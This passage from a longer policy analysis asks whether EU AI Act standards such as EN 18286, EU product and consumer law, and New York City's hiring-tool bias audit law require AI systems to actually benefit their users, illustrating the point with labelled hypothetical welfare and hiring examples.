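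Sales material, however, counts towards the intended purpose, so a provider that advertises an easier shift for nurses may have made that part of the purpose. The provider could argue that an easier shift is a benefit of the tool, not a use for it. Even so, the link between advertising and validation gives buyers some protection against inflated claims.

The draft takes its definition of validation from metrology, the science of measurement. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market and must document the plans, test procedures and limits for acceptable results. A tool that passed every test in its specification could still fail validation if the specification did not suit an emergency department.

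Usability has a smaller role. The draft mentions it in a clause on staff competence, which requires the provider to consider how a system's usability and accessibility for different people, including those with disabilities, affect the skills its staff need. The provider has to employ or consult people who understand usability, but the clause sets no level of usability for the product.

Instructions for use must be clear and accessible to the intended deployers and contain what they need to operate the system in a way that is "fit for its intended purpose". This wording keeps part of Juran's phrase, but it refers to the purpose the provider has written down, whereas Juran meant the user's purpose.

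Once the system is on sale, the provider must gather information from deployers and, where applicable, from the people who operate the system. It must also track whether its measures against risk are working, drawing on feedback from affected persons. The draft also recommends a channel for deployers to give feedback about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That channel would cover a report that nurses ignore most alerts, since a patient could die as a result, but probably not a complaint that the tool takes too many clicks.

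Management reviews allow for a wider range of comments. They should consider feedback from interested parties, and their written conclusions must include any improvement to the AI system "related to interested party requirements". That wording is closer to ISO 9001 than the rest of the draft is. But the draft's narrow definition of "requirement" still applies, so an auditor could not easily insist that a provider act on a request that was not obligatory.

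The draft gives its fullest treatment of other people's views in an annex on consultation about fundamental rights. A provider following the annex would

- set aside staff and money for consulting affected people or their representatives,
- map who might suffer, looking especially for disadvantaged groups,
- decide what the consultation is meant to find out,
- choose a method that people can take part in and tell them enough about the system to do so, and
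- document the findings and report back.

Consultation should start before design and development, and it may lead the provider to change the intended purpose. That would give affected people influence when it matters most. But the annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, and the main text recommends only that providers "consider" consultation. The draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" in its example of AI for recruiting or managing workers, but an auditor still could not fail a provider that had considered consultation and rejected it.

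Suppose the nurses want to silence repeated alerts about patients a doctor has already seen. The provider could add this feature because it treats fewer interruptions as part of the intended purpose, because its risk assessment shows that repeated alerts make nurses miss new ones, or just because it wants to. In the first two cases, the feature gets a written specification, a test and a place in the audit. In the third, it gets none of these and competes for engineers' time with features that do. The definitions therefore allow useful work that has no connection to a legal requirement, but they make it more likely that other work will displace it.

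### What the presumption of conformity covers

The presumption of conformity applies only to the provisions that the standard covers. The October 2025 draft lists these provisions in an annex, but the legal effect depends on the corresponding annex in the published edition and on any restriction in the Commission's decision.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Coverage in the draft |
|---|---|---|
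| Article 11(1), first sentence | Preparing technical documentation and keeping it up to date | Covered |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system that ensures compliance | Covered as far as Article 17 contains the obligations |
| Article 17(1)(a) to (f) | Compliance strategy, design, development, testing and validation, technical specifications, data management | Covered |
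| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | Covered if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) to (m) | Monitoring after sale, incident reports, communication, records, resources, accountability | Covered |
| Article 17(2) | Adapting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Covered |

Nearly all of this concerns the company and its procedures. If the triage provider follows EN 18286, an authority must presume that the provider has proper procedures for testing accuracy, but not that the tool is accurate. Accuracy falls under Articles 9 to 15, and the draft claims no coverage of those articles apart from one sentence about documentation. Separate standards are to cover risk management, data, bias, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The presumption for risk management depends on the provider having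 a system that meets Article 9, which EN 18286 alone cannot guarantee.

In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the Act as attaching the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. Smith, writing about the draft, said only that following it would "hopefully" create a presumption for Article 17. The Commission has since cited a standard that consists almost entirely of Article 17 procedures, so it evidently sees no obstacle to such a presumption. CEN-CENELEC's publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, likewise presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17 in particular.

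### The case for defining quality as compliance

The best argument for the European definition is that the buyers of high-risk AI are often not the people at risk. CEN-CENELEC's announcement gives hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. An employer may be pleased with a tool that cuts 2,000 applications to 20, even if it rejects everyone who took a long break to raise children. The rejected applicants are not customers, and most will never know which product assessed them. A provider that has to protect fundamental rights could not count this tool as a success, however satisfied the employer was.

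ANEC, a consumer organisation, has supported the standard on similar grounds. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements to strengthen consumer protection and accountability. The notice says the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. It is not an independent assessment, because the standards bodies published it on their own website and ANEC helped to write the standard. But it suggests that consumer representatives in standardisation wanted enforceable protection more than a promise of satisfaction.

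Defining quality as compliance also gives assessors something they can check. The draft requires specifications to be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and capable of verification or validation. Customers' expectations rarely meet that standard, and two hospitals may expect contradictory things. Clear criteria matter even more because, as Smith notes, most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own conformity. If quality depended on expectations, a provider could choose the ones it had already met, and an authority later investigating an accident would have trouble proving the provider's assessment wrong.

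Democratic authority is another argument for deriving quality from the AI Act. The European Parliament and ministers from the member states adopted the Act, while standards committees consist of unelected experts. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". If such a committee decided what counts as a benefit to nurses, job applicants or suspects, it would be making policy. Relying on the Act restricts the committee to working out what legislators have already decided.

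On this view, the law should concentrate on harms that buyers have little reason to prevent and leave usefulness to the market, where buyers can protect their own interests. A hospital can try a triage tool for a month and refuse to buy it if it isn't useful. A provider whose customers want it to follow ISO 9001 alongside EN 18286 can combine the two sets of procedures, because the draft does not require a separate quality management system.

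Smith observes that equating quality with compliance surprises many people who don't know regulatory quality systems. Medical device companies, for example, have long worked under a quality standard built around regulation.

### Objections to the standard

The argument from markets assumes that buyers can tell a useful product from a useless one and care about the difference, which is not always true. The hospital's managers may never ask the night nurses about the product, and a job applicant is not the buyer. The certificate may also mislead buyers. A manager could reasonably take a provider's certified "quality management system" as evidence of a good product. The standard's full title and its definitions each make clear that it is not, but few buyers read a standard's definitions. Hospitals can protect themselves by testing tools on their own wards before buying, but a small hospital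 may not have the money to do so.

The claim that assessors get checkable criteria also needs qualification, because the draft requires a provider to write down numerical limits or other measures for acceptable test results but fixes none of them. The provider can therefore set its own pass marks, even though it is not allowed to choose its own controls. A defender can reply that no general standard could sensibly set such numbers for every sector, and that guidance should come from the separate standards for accuracy and risk management. Until those standards gain legal effect, assessors will have to rely heavily on the provider's own reasoning.

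Another reason for caution comes from employment law, where Edelman, Krieger and their colleagues found that American judges came to accept grievance procedures as evidence of fairness without asking whether they worked. The draft likewise requires policies, assigned roles, reviews and extensive documentation. It treats a quality management system as effective when the system and its AI products align with the standard's requirements, which comes close to defining effectiveness as compliance with the standard. The requirements do include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and providers must use indicators and feedback to track whether their measures reduce risk. An assessor could catch an ineffective procedure by examining those indicators closely, rather than accepting their existence as sufficient evidence, as the judges did with grievance procedures.

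The standard's weak point for workers is consultation. Trade unions could comment on the draft through their European confederation, but the national standards bodies voted on it. A union could fairly object that the standard makes consulting workers optional even though one of its examples calls it essential. The committee could answer that its mandate is limited and that compulsory consultation would add a duty legislators had not written into Article 17. That defense is consistent with the democratic argument for the standard, but it also means the committee cannot repair an omission in the Act even when its own members recognise one.

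Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, disputes the democratic argument. In 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). It concluded that the Commission should publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and make consultants disclose their clients.

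In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and it required reports every six months on matters including the participation of small companies and civil society. About a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and it chose to assess the final texts in-house as well. After a standard's citation, the Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection. But the Commission maintained that technical content is the standards bodies' responsibility. When Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the experts' affiliations, officials said they held no documents showing them.

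These checks protect the legislators' target better than they protect users. The Commission checks whether a standard reflects the Act, and a formal objection has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the essential requirements. Neither lets anyone challenge a standard for leading to lawful but useless products.

If industry does dominate the committee, that would be a strong reason not to let it define user benefit, since the companies selling AI would then write their own definition of a good product. But the committee could also favour its members when the target is legal compliance, by choosing the cheapest plausible reading of each legal duty. Outsiders would find this hard to detect without minutes or members' affiliations, and they have to buy EN 18286 from standards sellers such as iTeh to read it.

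Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, has taken up part of the complaint. Her office's notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), is dated 27 November, six weeks after EN 18286 took effect. Greater openness could still influence the standards on risk management and accuracy, which will cover the product itself in more detail.

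## What the EU AI Act does not require a system to do

EN 18286's definition of quality covers only what the AI Act requires. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, oblige the provider to control risks, document the design and declare the system's accuracy. None of them obliges the provider to show that the system helps anyone or does better than the people or software it replaces.

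### Articles 9 to 15

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the latest changes to these articles. The table summarises the current wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked.

| Article | What the provider must do | Closest it comes to benefit |
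|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The system must perform consistently for its intended purpose |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state assumptions about what the data measure, and look for bias | The assumptions may reveal that the data measure the wrong thing |
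| 11, technical documentation | Describe the design, testing and performance before sale, and keep the description current | The provider must explain what the system optimises for and why its metrics are appropriate |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Logs can help to reveal failures in use |
| 13, information for deployers | Supply clear instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | A buyer can compare the declared accuracy with that of its own staff |
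| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The person in charge can decide not to use it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, declare the accuracy, and protect the system against errors and attacks | Accuracy must be appropriate to the intended purpose |

The July 2026 amendments changed the text of only two of these articles, and neither change concerns user benefit. The amendments moved the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which extends it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Article 11 already let small and medium-sized companies document their systems on a simplified form, and the amendments extended this option to some slightly larger companies.

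Article 9 comes closest to requiring a comparison. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and whatever risk remains after the provider's precautions must be "acceptable". An assessor can't easily judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing what people gain in return, or how large the risk was before. The assessor could reasonably ask about both, but Article 9 doesn't require the provider to have an answer. Medical device law, by contrast, requires risk to be weighed against clinical benefit.

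Article 7 lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses. When it does, it must consider, among other criteria, the size and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society. Benefit can therefore influence how strictly the EU regulates a category of systems, but no provider has to show that its own product is beneficial.

### Who decides what accuracy is appropriate

A defender of the Act could answer that Article 15 already covers usefulness, because a tool that doesn't work can't be appropriately accurate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) supports this reading by interpreting accuracy as performance, which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission also explains that accuracy here means more than a statistical score.

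This reading would exclude some useless products. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. If 2 people in every 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, although it never finds a case. Its provider could not reasonably claim that the program achieves the purpose of detecting melanoma.

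The difficulty is that the provider chooses the system's purpose. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. An employer may read a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. If the provider's stated purpose is to predict how long people stay, accurate predictions achieve it, whether or not the employer ends up with better staff.

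The provider's advertising limits this power, and so does the provider's duty to consider foreseeable misuse, which may include reading the forecast as a measure of character. But the provider can address that risk with a warning in the instructions, and it still doesn't have to show that the forecasts improve hiring.

The provider also proposes the pass mark, because the Act sets no metric or threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim of adequate accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough. Each involves a value judgement. For example, a developer who counts a missed melanoma as 20 times worse than a false alarm is deciding how many unnecessary examinations one earlier diagnosis is worth. The researchers expect the harmonised standard on accuracy, still in preparation, to concentrate on procedure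 and leave most of these choices to providers, subject to later review by the authorities.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for assessing recruitment tools against Article 15. One of its questions is "What is the threshold for the appropriate level of accuracy?", which the provider has to answer. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the provisions on robustness similarly underspecified.

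Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI when meeting the Act's requirements, so a tool that was good enough in 2027 may no longer be good enough in 2030. But this compares a tool with other AI technology, so where every available tool does worse than experienced staff, a provider can match the state of the art and still sell a tool that makes decisions worse.

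### A compliant tool that does worse than caseworkers

Suppose a city's welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them from people who qualify for an emergency payment because they are about to run out of money for food or rent. The others can wait six weeks for an ordinary decision. Caseworkers used to read every application, but the office has replaced most of its caseworkers with an AI tool that decides who qualifies for the emergency payment. The remaining caseworkers check its results. The figures are invented.

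| Per 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them urgent | Caseworkers | Tool alone | Tool with human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent applicants identified | 800 | 700 | 740 |
| Urgent applicants missed | 200 | 300 | 260 |
| Other applicants marked urgent by mistake | 900 | 1,350 | 1,200 |
| Applications sorted correctly | 89% | 83.5% | 85.4% |

The remaining caseworkers correct some of the tool's errors, but the office still misses 60 more urgent applicants than before and marks 300 more non-urgent ones as urgent.

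The provider's instructions accurately state that the tool finds 70% of urgent cases and correctly leaves 85% of the others in the ordinary queue. The technical documents are complete, the logs work, and the provider trained the tool on representative applications and checked it for bias. Staff can override any result. In the risk file, the provider acknowledges that people the tool misses may go hungry, describes what it did to reduce their number, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable because staff check the results and applicants can appeal. The provider may assess its own conformity, so no outsider has to review that conclusion before the tool goes on sale.

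As the deployer, the welfare office must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to intervene, monitor the tool and tell applicants about it. As a public body, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the tool. That assessment covers who may suffer, how, and what the office will do about it, but not whether caseworkers do better without the tool. An office that knew its own staff found 80% would see from the declared 70% that the tool finds fewer, but many offices have probably never measured their staff's rate.

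A market surveillance authority could still object. Going without food damages health, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises an entitlement to social assistance, so the authority could decide that the remaining risk is unacceptable or that the tool's accuracy is inappropriate. Even if it found no breach, it could use Article 82 to demand changes to a system that endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. But it would first need a reason to investigate, and then evidence of how well the caseworkers had done. Nobody had to collect that evidence, and it may be too late to do so once the caseworkers have left.

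The office might also have a good reason to use the tool. If the tool cut the ordinary wait from six weeks to two, applicants as a group could be better off despite the 60 additional missed cases. The Act allows the office to make and publish that comparison but doesn't require it.

### Systems and harms outside the requirements

Articles 9 to 15 do not yet bind anyone. The European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

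Systems already on the market by then stay outside the requirements unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling the same model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the welfare tool went on sale in November 2027, its provider would have almost three years before the requirements applied, as long as it made no significant design changes.

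Many systems don't have to meet Articles 9 to 15 because the Act doesn't classify them as high-risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that AI outside the listed categories is largely outside the Act. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that this leaves accuracy unregulated in most everyday uses of language models, such as summarising legal documents or answering questions about health. Its broader argument holds, but it wrongly includes evaluating CVs among these uses. Annex III lists tools that filter job applications as high-risk.

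Two experiments reviewed by Mukundan and colleagues show what can go wrong in uses that Annex III does not list. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better than a control group during practice, but worse once they lost access. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the problem. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and found that those using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, even though the models did well by themselves. Annex III covers AI that grades students or uses those grades to steer their learning, but not a tutor that only explains mathematics, nor a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

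The July 2026 amendments also narrowed the classification of AI inside regulated products. A component used only to assist users, improve performance, save effort or add convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This limit is sensible for a law about risk, but it excludes many functions whose purpose is to be useful.

Providers can also take some systems out of the high-risk category themselves. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

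- it performs a narrow procedural task,
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished,
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement unless a person properly reviews the result, or
- it prepares material for an assessment.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Since the July amendments, the provider no longer has to include a summary of those reasons in the database entry. Authorities can still request the full assessment and fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation, so the welfare tool would remain high-risk.

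Even for a high-risk system, Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the provider need not deal with a tool that wastes the welfare office's budget or makes every applicant enter the same details twice. Because the Charter of Fundamental Rights is broad, lawyers may be able to present some of these problems as rights violations, but it will usually not cover money and time lost by the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that separate rules for an AI system and the online platform it runs on may miss harms caused by their interaction.

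A system can also be accurate and harmless but provide no benefit. If the welfare tool made exactly the same decisions as the caseworkers, and they still read every application, the office would pay for the tool and get nothing in return, but the provider would not have broken any rule in Articles 9 to 15.

### The functionality criticism

The criticism that AI policy neglects whether products work owes much to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that companies, journalists and even critics of AI tended to assume that deployed systems worked, and so moved straight to questions such as fairness and trust. It also argued that a product that does not work should not be on the market, so there is no need to weigh its costs against its benefits.

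One study selected 283 cases from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, all from 2012 to 2021 and all involving a failure of the technology that reportedly caused harm. It sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading communication. For example, a Michigan system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Idaho built a formula to limit assistance for people with disabilities after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors. Officials who heard appeals there felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring deployers to give overseers both authority and expertise, although a caseworker with hundreds of results to check may still defer to the tool.

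Raji and colleagues gave the draft AI Act some credit for requiring performance checks before sale, but thought it was mainly concerned with other issues. They also recognised that functionality is hard to define. Defining it as fitness for an intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Defining it as meeting the seller's claims is also incomplete, because a system may meet the seller's specification without solving the buyer's problem. This second objection applies to the final Act, which judges performance against a purpose that the provider writes.

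A database of incidents can't show how often AI products fail, because nobody reports the ones that work. AI models have also become far more capable since 2022, so the claim that many products don't work at all is weaker now. The welfare tool illustrates a version of the criticism that has weakened less. The tool works as described, but the office would have done better to keep its caseworkers.

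Later work brought this criticism into mainstream discussion of AI risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced a taxonomy of functionality problems and warned that laboratory evaluations might miss some of them because they appear only in real use. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) includes insufficient accuracy among the sources of risk that Articles 9 to 15 implicitly address. This supports the view that the Act deals with malfunction, though as a source of harm rather than a lack of benefit.

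Mukundan and colleagues extend the criticism but also challenge part of it. Raji and colleagues thought functionality was often easier to measure than other ethical concerns. Mukundan and colleagues reply, in effect, that measuring accuracy is the easy part. A system may predict outcomes well without its scores leading to better decisions, because the result also depends on how staff and applicants respond to them.

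They propose that an institution should prepare a "Validity Case" for each important claim it relies on, setting out the evidence, the uses that the evidence supports and what will happen if the evidence fails. They also want evaluators to compare a system with existing practice and ask whether a less intrusive alternative could achieve the same benefit. They think the AI Act partly addresses these questions, since Article 10 already makes providers examine their assumptions about what the data measure, and they want to build on that.

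A randomised trial could provide some of the evidence. The welfare office could randomly assign applications to the tool or to caseworkers, then investigate a sample from each group to find out who had needed an emergency payment. This would have exposed the problem in the example. But Mukundan and colleagues caution that a trial supports a conclusion only about the outcome it measured, in the setting where it was run. Another city might have different applicants or less experienced caseworkers, and a small provider could not afford a trial in each one. A legal duty to prove benefit would therefore need rules on how far a result from one setting applies to others.

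### Consumer and product liability law

The EU can reply that it never meant the AI Act to do all this alone. The Act leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, and the preamble to the EU's amending regulation describes the Act's requirements as addressing risks specific to AI. Two other laws come closer to protecting people from products that fail them.

The Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers something close to Juran's fitness for use. Digital content and services must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use products of that type, and for any particular purpose that the consumer mentioned before buying and the trader accepted. The trader can't avoid these requirements by describing the purpose narrowly in a manual, although a consumer can expressly and separately agree to a product that lacks a normal feature. If a budgeting app gives useless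 advice, the buyer can demand a repair and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract.

This protects people who buy AI for themselves. The welfare office is not a consumer, so it has to rely on its contract and national law. Applicants have no contract with the provider.

The new Product Liability Directive protects people whether or not they bought the product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Raji and colleagues had raised doubt about whether American product liability law covers software, because they found no verdict based on defective software. The directive removes that doubt in the EU. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

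A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is mainly a test of safety, but for some products safety and usefulness are the same thing. When a product exists to prevent damage, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. A smoke alarm that never sounds is defective even though it doesn't cause fires. By the same reasoning, a hospital triage tool that misses obvious heart attacks might be defective.

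The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data that people don't use professionally. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant cannot claim under it for the lost salary alone. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people bring claims for a wider range of harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

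Complying with the AI Act is not a general defence under either directive. A manufacturer can escape product liability by pointing to compliance only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, which will be rare because Articles 9 to 15 seldom prescribe a particular design. Compliance may still help as evidence that the product was reasonably safe. Non-compliance can hurt the manufacturer's case more than compliance helps it, because a court must presume the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

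These laws leave the people in the welfare example with little protection. Someone who became ill after six weeks without money might have a product liability claim, if a court accepted that the tool was defective and had caused the illness, but someone who borrowed at high interest to pay the rent would not. Both could appeal the office's decision, ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it, and complain to the market surveillance authority if they suspected a breach of the Act. An appeal might win them the payment, but it would not require the office to show that the tool was better than its caseworkers.

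Appeals also cannot solve the problem of proof. The office now misses 260 urgent applicants a year, up from 200, but nobody can say which of the 260 a caseworker would have found.

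## Audit laws for hiring tools in New York City and frontier developers in Illinois

The welfare office in the last example could replace its caseworkers without measuring how applicants fared. A New York City employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants has to measure at least one effect on them, how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the companies that train the most powerful AI models. New York's auditor only has to calculate a result. The Illinois auditor will have to judge whether a company has followed rules that are largely its own.

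### Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or assess employees for promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to audit the tool for bias, and they must post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and how to request an alternative, though they don't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

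These duties fall on the employer as deployer, whereas the EU AI Act puts most of its duties for hiring tools on the provider. A city can regulate local employers more easily than software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the training data or the inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

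The law is commonly known as the city's "AI Bias Law", according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), but it doesn't prohibit bias. An employer that publishes figures showing its tool selects women half as often as men has complied. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that American employers have long used, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate of the group selected most often, though not as proof of illegal discrimination.

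### A random tool and a predictive tool

The main statistic in a New York audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 40% of each group would do it well. One tool picks applicants at random, while another predicts job performance.

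| | Random tool | Predictive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 250 (25%) | 300 (30%) |
| Women selected | 250 (25%) | 240 (24%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Selected applicants who would do the job well | 200 of 500 (40%) | 378 of 540 (70%) |

The random tool has a perfect impact ratio but gives the employer no information about the applicants. The predictive tool would fall below the four-fifths line if it selected one fewer woman. The audit doesn't include the last row, which is the only one that shows whether a tool is worth using.

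An employer could improve its ratio by making the tool worse. If it used the predictive tool for half the applicants and picked at random from the rest, the ratio would rise to 0.89, but only 56% of those selected would do the job well.

A validity test would check whether people with higher scores later perform better at the job, which a bias audit does not do. It is harder to run than a bias audit because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. The employer could hire some applicants regardless of their scores, or score its existing staff and compare the results with their performance, but supervisors' ratings may themselves be biased. Federal law considers validity after a selection method is found to have a disparate impact, when the employer can defend the method by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. New York's law requires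 the ratio used to begin that inquiry but does not require evidence that the tool is job-related.

A validity test would not replace a measure of bias, however. Suppose the 378 good recruits in the table are 210 men and 168 women, which is 70% of the recruits of each sex. An employer looking only at its recruits would see no difference between the sexes. But 400 applicants of each sex would have done the job well, so a capable man had a 52.5% chance of selection and a capable woman only 42%. If only 320 women would have done it well, capable women would also have had a 52.5% chance. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so it can reveal a disparity in selection rates but can't explain it.

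*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) examined racial bias in résumé screening by language models and found that the bias reversed direction between model generations. Its size and direction depended on which model an employer used, when the developer had trained it and how the employer prompted it. An annual audit may therefore be out of date soon after a vendor changes the underlying model.

As with EN 18286, one can reasonably argue that the law should protect people who don't buy the product and leave buyers to judge whether it is useful. Employers pay for their own bad hires, so they have a reason to find out whether a tool works, although many may never check. Applicants also have an interest in whether it works, because capable people can lose jobs when a useless tool rejects them at random.

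### Employers outside the definition

The law covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the second phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on human decisions or other factors.

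Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, and an applicant can't tell which of them needs an audit. An employer needs one if it gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and references 30% each. It doesn't need one if it gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and the references 33%, provided the score never overrules the other two.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

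| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but the other 380 had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might send its notices only to applicants, so the students would not have seen them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a non-compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

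The employers' replies suggest that the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit whether or not it helps applicants. A year later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) also reported that the strict definition had let most employers conclude they were exempt.

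The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also found few audits when they searched for every one published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In *Auditing the Audits*, they report finding 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

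Some employers that knew the law covered them probably withheld their results. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Several auditors interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

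The published results are consistent with this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors thought that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market would violate the four-fifths rule. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

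### Problems with the published figures

Even if every employer published its audit, the figures would often be poor evidence of bias. An auditor may combine data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide a disparity completely. In this invented example, the tool selects women less often than men for both jobs, but more often overall.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
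|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Office jobs | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (30.8%) | 1.18 |

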